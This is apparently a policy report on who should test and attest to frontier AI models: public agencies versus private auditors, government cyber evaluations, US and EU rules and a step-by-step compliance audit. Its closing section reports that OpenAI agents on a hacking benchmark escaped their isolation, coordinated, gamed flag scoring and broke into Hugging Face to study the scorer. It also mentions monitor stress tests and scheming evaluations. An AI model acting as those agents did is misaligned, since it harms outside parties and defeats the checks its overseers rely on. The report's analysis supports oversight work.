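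Their other assumption, that a single threat may need up to a dozen auditors, allows a rough bottom-up estimate of staffing. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and each model needs a two-month test for each of four threats. With 12 people per test, those 40 tests would take 960 person-months a year, or 80 full-time staff. The body would also need managers, security specialists and people to supervise private auditors. A total in the low hundreds therefore looks plausible, but 2,000 looks far too high for this workload.

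Public bodies would need access as well as money for salaries. In the three industries with the highest scores, they can get information on demand. Stein and colleagues recommend giving them similar access to AI developers' models, facilities and security systems, and to what private auditors learn. They also recommend requiring security clearances for gray- and white-box audits of highly capable models.

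The division of labour can also change over time. In several of the industries, public bodies learned from years of direct access, wrote more standardised guidance and then let private auditors take over some of the work. This is a decent reason for the state to conduct audits itself early on, even if it intends to become mainly a supervisor. The handover can go too far, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, even in an industry where public bodies formally have a large role.

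### Who writes the test

The body that signs an attestation need not have written the test behind it. A memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative deals with the writing alone. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four approaches:

| Who develops the evaluation | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government AI institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive; does little for the growth of outside evaluators |
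| The institute together with contractors | Specialist skill, with classified information still available | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Third parties with grants from government or developers | Room for experiments and for several teams to replicate a result | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
| The AI developer | Skill and low cost | Conflict of interest; weaker oversight |

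The memo lists eight numbered criteria for choosing among these approaches, though it gives the total as nine. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise a test requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how strongly the test's author wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

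The decision-maker then finds out which actors can develop the test at all. Among those, the memo favours whoever would be fastest and most efficient, provided they are independent enough for the risk in question. If a capable actor's interests conflict with the public's, the decision-maker should ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how long that would take.

Under this sorting, two tests for much the same biological danger go to different bodies. Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes write the white-box tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, since this may require classified information. For trials of whether a model helps people by explaining unclassified material, they propose funding several third parties, and perhaps also requiring developers to write tests that others can verify. They warn against overestimating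 the need for security clearances, since much of biological testing can target harmless skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory method.

The memo adapts the logic of Stein and colleagues, and Stein helped with the workshop behind it, so its agreement with their paper is not independent confirmation. The memo does add the criterion of verifiability. A public body can rerun a finished test and look for mistakes, which limits the damage from a test author with a conflict of interest, but it can't check an auditor's judgment as easily. Lawmakers can therefore be less strict about who writes a test than about who judges the result, as long as the judge receives the records of how the author developed the test.

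### The case for private execution

Brundage and colleagues give private auditors a larger role. They propose auditing that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", much like the auditing of company accounts. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise them, and enforce consequences for negligent or misleading audits. They argue that governments adapt too slowly and struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that a mostly private system stops any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

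Speed is a good reason to let private groups develop tests, but a weaker reason to give them the final word on the results. Private organisations can usually hire people, buy computing power and abandon a failed method faster than an agency can. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly argue that, in developing tests, agencies have reason to be careful with taxpayers' money, while a startup can bet on an unproven one. But a private auditor can hire quickly and still lack a method that works. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR is private, and its standard measurement still broke down on GPT-5.6 Sol.

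Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway's (2026) commentary *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, but most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. An audit firm has to compete with those companies for staff, just as an agency does, although the firm can set its own salaries.

Governments have also built technical skill before. More than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration are technical specialists, according to Stein and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues call the limits on government structural, but this seems too strong, at least for skill, because higher pay would remove much of the problem within a few years.

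The argument about power is stronger. A government that regulates AI companies, buys their models and also certifies them has many ways to reward a friendly company or punish a critic. State bodies are also vulnerable to changes of government. According to Hatheway, industry sources told the New York Times that the current US administration had "sidelined" CAISI. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that budget cuts could turn a state institute into a single point of failure.

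However, this is an argument for having several assessors, and they need not all be private. If three firms perform every audit and depend on the same five clients, the system has a new bottleneck. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed private assessors, seem to have anticipated this. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the commentary newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the assessor market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. Public oversight also brings back some of the concentration, because an official who can withdraw an auditor's licence can influence what that auditor dares to report.

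### The case for government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, wants a government agency to review frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a framework under which developers could give the government early access to new models. Gottheimer said that the framework, being purely voluntary, "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). By September he was also arguing that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X, drawing on the Washington Examiner.

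According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he said in November that outside testers have a use but could not take over the government's role, because they have too little capacity and no security clearances.

His American AI Security Act, which he announced in September and introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make such reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially changed versions. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In most cases the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's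 recommendations.

When he announced the bill, Gottheimer denied that it was about stopping AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The bill's prospects are hard to judge. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

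This approach has several advantages. A compulsory review covers even the developers least willing to be audited. Reviewers with security clearances can compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. An agency also doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts, whereas a private market can fail in ways that benefit the developers who are its customers. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a badly designed system of third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

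Gottheimer's bill has weak points too. The NSA would get 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could deploy if the government missed its deadline. Capacity is therefore a problem for the NSA as well as for private reviewers. The review would also leave out much of what people worry about, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users. The agency also has a stake in the results, since its own work includes breaking into foreign networks. Hatheway, writing about an earlier White House plan, doubted that a review by intelligence officials under industry influence would be better than leaving the decision to company executives.

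Gottheimer's word "alone" allows for private audits alongside the government's, and Brundage and colleagues accept that public agencies do valuable testing. The practical disagreement is about which claims the state must attest to, and the answer depends on why a claim would need the state's attestation.

### Three grounds for choosing the state

**Secret knowledge.** The state may know which step in making a weapon stops most attackers, and it can't share that knowledge widely. This is a good but narrow reason to choose a public assessor. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some private staff can get security clearances, but that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and impossible for the most sensitive material. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the state's reasoning.

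**Power to compel.** A private auditor working under contract sees only what the contract allows. Developers sometimes offer extensive access. New Jersey 101.5 reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment. But a company can withdraw access it has volunteered, whereas the state can order a developer to open its records and can stop a release if the developer refuses.

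The state can use this power without having its own officials do the examining. A law can oblige a developer to admit a private auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would for its yearly compliance audits. The need for compulsion is therefore only sometimes a reason for the state to conduct an audit itself, rather than give legal force to a private one.

**Democratic authority.** Suppose all the experts agree that a new model would raise the yearly chance of an engineered outbreak by 1 in 50,000 but also speed up cancer research. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that trade for people who never agreed to it. An elected government, or an official who answers to one, has a claim to decide because the public can vote the government out.

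That claim does not depend on technical competence. The world's best virologist might improve on the estimate of 1 in 50,000, but would have no better right than the minister to accept the risk for everyone else. Likewise, if a private firm forecasts outbreaks more accurately than any agency, the government should use its forecasts, but the firm's record does not entitle it to choose how much danger other people must bear.

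Being elected doesn't give a government the technical skill to measure a model. A minister can honestly state that the government accepts a model's risk, but a minister who certified that the model is safe would be presenting a political decision as a technical finding.

The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), would hand much of this decision to private assessors. With a standard as open as "benefits outweigh risks", the assessor would be setting the acceptable level of risk. The bill's defenders could reply that Congress would exercise democratic authority by passing the standard and delegating its application. That would be convincing if Congress set a level that an assessor could apply.

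An outbreak would spread across borders to people who have no vote in the country that approves the model. This weakens that government's democratic claim to decide for them, but a private auditor has an even weaker claim.

### From a claim to an assessor

The procedure below determines whether a claim should go to a public assessor, a private assessor, both jointly, or nobody. The decision-maker should first split the claim into parts that each have a single criterion, then apply the steps to each part.

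1. **Remove any judgment that a risk is acceptable.** Send it to an accountable public authority, which issues a decision and not an attestation. If that authority has already set a measurable limit, treat compliance with the limit as a factual claim and continue.
2. **Check for a clear criterion and a valid method.** If either is missing, the answer is *nobody*. Assessors can still publish their measurements.
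3. **Check for secrets.** If the work depends on information that private assessors may not hold, the answer is *public*, provided a state body has the skill. Otherwise it is *nobody*.
4. **Check access.** A private assessor needs a legal right to the evidence, or a contract that doesn't let the developer block an unwelcome finding. Without either, the answer is *public* if a state body has the necessary powers and skill, and *nobody* if none does.
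5. **Compare skill and capacity.** If only one side has a competent team, choose that side. If each has part of the skill, the answer is *joint*. If both could do the whole job, choose *private*, which saves scarce public staff for work that only they can do. If neither could, the answer is *nobody*.
6. **Decide who picks a private assessor.** If the harm could be severe or is poorly understood, a public body should make the appointment. For well-understood risks and standard tests, the developer can choose.

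If the parts get different answers, the overall answer is *joint*, and each body signs only for its own part. Any part that nobody can assess should appear in the published result as unassessed.

For the pathogen claim, suppose a public authority has decided that the model may raise novices' laboratory success rate by at most five percentage points. A publicly appointed private team could run the trial, and a state body would handle any tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The authority still decides whether five points is an acceptable limit, and neither assessor attests that it is.

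The table shows where the seven kinds of claim would usually end up, assuming that competent teams exist and have access.

| Kind of claim | Usual answer | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and computing power | Private | The assessor compares statements with records |
| Compliance | Private | The framework supplies the criterion, and a law can open the records |
| Information security | Joint | Private testers can check ordinary controls; claims about foreign intelligence services may depend on secrets |
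| Capability | Joint | Some tests need classified knowledge and many do not |
| Behaviour | Private for rates in a stated test; nobody for conduct in general | Models may recognise tests |
| Strength of safeguards | Private, or joint if the attacker is a foreign state | Testers can report on a stated attacker and a stated effort |
| Adequacy | Nobody | The level of acceptable risk is a political decision, and the method is missing |

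The most disputable rule is the preference for private assessors when state bodies and private firms are both competent. Someone who shares Gottheimer's concerns could instead prefer state bodies for claims about mass-casualty weapons, arguing that even a firm appointed by the state may hope for other work from the developer. This would require a larger public staff, and reviews would be slower until the state had hired it.

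## What state bodies can attest

A state body has a clear advantage when the evidence is classified, or when the developer would not hand it over without a legal order. Most of the testing that governments have made public so far concerns cyberattacks, where private teams can do much of the same work. This testing has produced useful measurements but very few attestations.

### Claims that need secrets or legal powers

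For the pathogen claim, a state laboratory could attest that its staff worked with an unfiltered version of the model for six weeks and got no usable instructions for any step on a classified list. Readers would have to trust the list, although a government could let an ally's laboratory check it.

The case for state attestation is weaker for cyberattacks, because private firms don't need secrets to build a simulated network and let a model attack it. But intelligence agencies know more about how well power grids and ministries are defended, so they can better judge what success in a simulation means for real networks. They can also warn the defenders of those networks before the model goes on sale.

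Legal powers matter most for facts that are easy to check but hard to access, such as whether a developer has an unreleased model more capable than the one it submitted, or what its agents did during an incident. An official with a legal right to the records can attest to what they contain, provided the law punishes anyone who withholds or falsifies them.

A duty to disclose adds little without a penalty. In October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a report that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. An official who certified the resulting list would be certifying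 only the incidents that companies chose to report.

### The UK institute's network ranges

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the best public record of any state tester. One of its cyber tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An AI agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to carry out 32 steps, from scouting to complete control. The institute estimates that these steps would take a human about 20 hours.

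The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill against industrial equipment.

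A month later, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. By Wilson's method, 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of such comparisons. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the newer version is probably better because it also solved Cooling Tower.

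The margins matter much less for the claim that the model *can* carry out such an attack, because a single completed run would support it. The institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. In substance this is close to an attestation, although the institute published it as a blog post, with no formal criterion or certificate.

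The institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Its test ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute also did not state in either post that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough or that the model was fit for release, and its tests could not have supported either statement.

Such a finding can expire quickly. The newer version would have made an attestation that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" out of date within about a month, even though Anthropic had not launched a new model. A state body therefore needs to name the exact version it tested.

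The institute is also running out of hard tests. Its suite of shorter cyber tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth after the institute lifted its cap on how much text the model could process. The institute can therefore attest that a model reaches the top of the scale, but not how far beyond it the model could go. It is now building ranges with active defences.

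### CAISI's agreements and capacity

The US government's tester has published much less. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to MeriTalk. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never given it a permanent basis in law.

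OpenAI and Anthropic signed the center's first voluntary testing agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. AI Law Wiki (2026) says these agreements let government evaluators test models before release, including in classified environments. A state body needs this access to attest to claims about weapons.

The best-known publication of the US center for AI safety is a late-2025 comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. The center then stopped publishing reports. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, says that Congress began asking in August why the center no longer published its findings on the safety of AI systems. Unpublished tests may still inform officials well, but they give the public no statement to rely on.

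The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million and says this is too little to assess models systematically. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per employee, these budgets would pay for 33 to 50 people, with nothing left for computing or secure buildings. By the rough estimate given earlier, testing ten models a year for four threats would take about 80 people. The $100 million that Sexton wants would pay for over 300, or for fewer people with proper equipment.

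The center's leadership has been unstable too. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. There is also some disagreement about what the center is for. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it should focus on standards, which is what NIST does well. But an agency that writes good testing standards may not have the staff to test a new model in 30 days.

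### Voluntary scrutiny under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed his order on early government access to frontier models on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a signing in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. The document also sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose "trusted partners" who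 get the model early.

The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, not to the public, though press accounts often fail to distinguish the two. The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Its benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so it creates no process for the pathogen claim. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

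The NSA director's decision is the closest thing to an attestation in the order, because a named official compares a model with a criterion. But outsiders can't see the criterion, and the director would be attesting that the model is dangerous enough to deserve attention. A model below the threshold could still be unsafe in other ways.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend for money on the government rather than on developers, and often on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting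 political pressure.

The government improvised a good deal in the first months under the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which are separate from the order, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to Sexton, the directive did not follow from any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier tests.

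Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. In July a source told Axios that OpenAI now had a "green light". A White House official replied that no permission is "required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

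Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI was legally free to launch, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon. Because the launch followed the tests, customers could reasonably infer that the government had found the model safe, although no official had attested to that.

The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside it. Nolan also writes that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review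 for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements.

Companies were reportedly told to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. This is partly sensible, because the British results changed so much with a newer version of Mythos Preview. But the government may learn little about the months in which a developer's own staff and agents use an earlier version.

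OpenAI also submitted GPT-6 Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Such cooperation is useful and has let officials look at several leading models. But the companies most likely to refuse are probably those with the most to hide, and the order gives officials no recourse if they do.

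Political pressure is harder to measure. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the center's findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The critics have the better argument about attestations, because the White House also negotiates with the companies over releases.

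### The EU AI Office's power to evaluate

The EU can compel providers to submit to evaluation. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested do not establish whether the provider complies with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

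The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, provided they have relevant expertise and are independent of any AI provider. This combines legal access with skills the AI Office may lack. It could work well for the pathogen claim, where the Office could appoint virologists for two months instead of employing them permanently. The Office would still need enough skilled staff to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

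The enforcement rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Enterprise DNA, 2026). The AI Office does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 yet, so there is no evidence of how quickly it can get access or how good its experts' work will be.

The power doesn't settle adequacy claims either, because the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

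### Proposals for compulsory vetting

Two American proposals would also replace voluntary cooperation with a legal duty. Sexton's memo calls for a compulsory review of every frontier model before release, by either CAISI or licensed private assessors. A model that failed could not go on sale. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any block on a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

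Sexton's best argument is that the government already blocks models but has no procedure for doing so. He points out that GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but met a very different response, and that the administration lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining why. A statute would at least make the government publish a criterion and apply it to everyone. Sexton acknowledges the drawbacks of giving the job to CAISI. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision, while new models appear every few months, and a future White House could misuse the power to block releases.

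The weak point in Sexton's proposal is that he wants the review to answer whether the model is safe to release. He himself writes that calling a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact. As with other adequacy claims, it would be better for CAISI to report what it measured and leave the release decision to an official who answers to Congress.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and has long experience of secret research. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a covered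 model unless they complied. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

A threshold in computing power is crude, since a more efficient model could be dangerous and still fall below it. But an assessor can check from records whether a model crosses it, which nobody outside the government can do with the classified threshold in the June order. The fine of $365 million a year is under 1% of revenue for a developer with yearly sales of $40 billion, so the ban on release would have to be the main deterrent.

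As reported, the bill would require developers to take part in the programme before releasing a model, but not to pass a test. Developers would receive formal reports on their models' risks, and the department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress. This fits the competence principle better than Sexton's plan does, because the state would measure first and set standards later. The drawback is that a developer could apparently release a model even if its results were alarming. The list of things to test is also too ambitious. It includes attacks on infrastructure, which the department might well be able to test, but also scheming by models and the erosion of civil liberties, for which no accepted tests exist.

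### The 737 MAX and the state's signature on other people's work

A short-staffed agency will be tempted to sign off on work others have done. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to make certification findings on its behalf, and by the end of the Boeing 737 MAX programme it had delegated most of them. After the two crashes in 2018 and 2019, several official inquiries examined how the arrangement had failed.

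Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The sensor gave false readings on both flights. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed a response within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the session, and none told the agency.

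Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change, although some of the agency's flight-test staff did. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel of aviation authorities similarly found in 2019 that separate groups had received information about the software in fragments, which made its full effect hard to recognise.

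The FAA office responsible for Boeing also had only about 45 staff to oversee some 1,500 company employees in the delegation programme. The House committee stressed that the aircraft crashed twice in less than five months even though the FAA had found that it complied with the agency's regulations.

Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. An expert committee that advised the Transportation Secretary in 2020 judged the certification system effective overall and recommended keeping delegation. Congress also kept delegation but tightened the rules later that year. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it inside manufacturers, and it must review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating findings on critical design features.

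State bodies that test AI already depend on some help from developers, though far less than the FAA depended on Boeing. OpenAI's experts were available while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and an agency with a few dozen staff could easily come to rely on a developer's experts to explain surprising results. Testers could also miss a change made to the model after the tests, much as the certification engineers missed the change to MCAS. A law could require developers to report every such change, and the state body could compare the released version with the one it tested.

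CAISI also uses tests that private companies help to write. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, worked with the center on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

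These results are useful, and because the questions are private, developers will find it harder to train their models on them. But Scale has commercial ties to the industry, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a large stake in it in 2025. Before CAISI signs for a DualChem score, its own chemists should at least check a sample of the questions and answers, and its staff should rerun the test on the version going on sale. If CAISI does only part of this, it should identify in the attestation which results came from Scale.

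## What private auditors can attest

Private auditors can check most of a developer's claims about its own conduct against release checklists, test logs and access records, none of which require a security clearance to read. Private teams had substantial internal access to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but only by invitation and on terms that gave the companies a large say.

### Claims that suit a private auditor

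Private auditors are best suited to attest to compliance, and claims about internal controls are similar. Suppose a safety framework states that software monitors every AI agent working inside the company and that a person reviews each alert within a day. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists and check whether a sample of alerts was reviewed on time. The auditor can also stage misconduct and count the alerts to test whether the monitor catches it. OpenAI has already worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors, according to a company announcement quoted in the thezvi newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

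Commercial firms have long done information-security work of this kind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The advisers also helped identify changes to reduce future risk. This is ordinary consulting, but a firm that has helped design a fix should not later attest that the fix works.

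Private teams also test capabilities and behaviour where no secret knowledge is needed. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work (OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*). In July 2026 Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). Such a comparison is easier to attest than an absolute claim, because a flaw in the test will often affect all the models compared.

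### A compliance audit, step by step

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example has promised to run three biological tests before every release, on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If any score exceeds a threshold, a safety committee must approve the release in writing. An auditor could take the following steps to check whether the company kept this promise over the past year.

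1. Scope: The auditor and the company agree on the period, the models and the version of the framework in force at each date, since companies revise their frameworks. They also agree on what the auditor may publish. If the framework covers models used only inside the company, those belong in the audit too.
2. Documents: The auditor turns each commitment into a yes-or-no question and asks for the record that would answer it, such as the dated log of each biological test. Where the framework uses a word like "appropriate", the auditor asks how the company interpreted it and when it settled on that reading.
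3. Interviews: The auditor talks to the people who ran the tests, preferably without their managers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.
4. Sampling of decisions: The auditor picks decisions from a complete list and follows each one from the test result to the signature. The company must not do the picking.
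5. Re-running of tests: The auditor repeats some of the biological tests on the stored model version and compares the scores with those that the committee saw.
6. Findings: For each commitment the auditor records that the company met it, did not meet it, or left too little evidence to tell. A missing log belongs in the last group, even if everyone remembers running the test.
7. Reply by the company: The company corrects factual errors, requests redactions and states what it will change. The auditor prints the reply beside the finding and doesn't blend the two.

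A company can do most to soften an audit when it replies to the findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. It is harder to defend when the finding is something the company can no longer fix, such as having skipped a test.

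The auditor should read every release decision, of which there may be only a handful, and sample the rest, because a sample can miss rare violations. Suppose the company made 200 routine safety decisions in the year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. A random sample of 30 would miss all 10 about 19% of the time, and a sample of 60 would miss them about 3% of the time. If the company broke its rules only once, a sample of 60 would miss it 70% of the time.

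METR has done something close to steps 2 and 6. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared part of Anthropic's published risk report with a private version and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model can cross such a threshold without being very dangerous, so a single verdict of "safe" would have hidden the possible crossing. Calling a crossing plausible is still some way short of finding that Anthropic misapplied its own rule, and an auditor should not present it as such a finding.

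### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public account of a private team working inside a frontier developer concerns the Hugging Face break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face together.

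OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. The team of three, two from METR and Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Six covered the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

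OpenAI first planned to host the three investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it probably overrepresented the worst offenders. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. To check how complete this set was, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. After allowing for gaps in the transcripts, they estimated that they had seen a bit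 over 90% of it. Any compliance auditor could use this technique, for example by starting from the computing records and looking for the matching safety decision.

The team found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they worked out how to generate the flags within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly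 to learn how the scorer worked.

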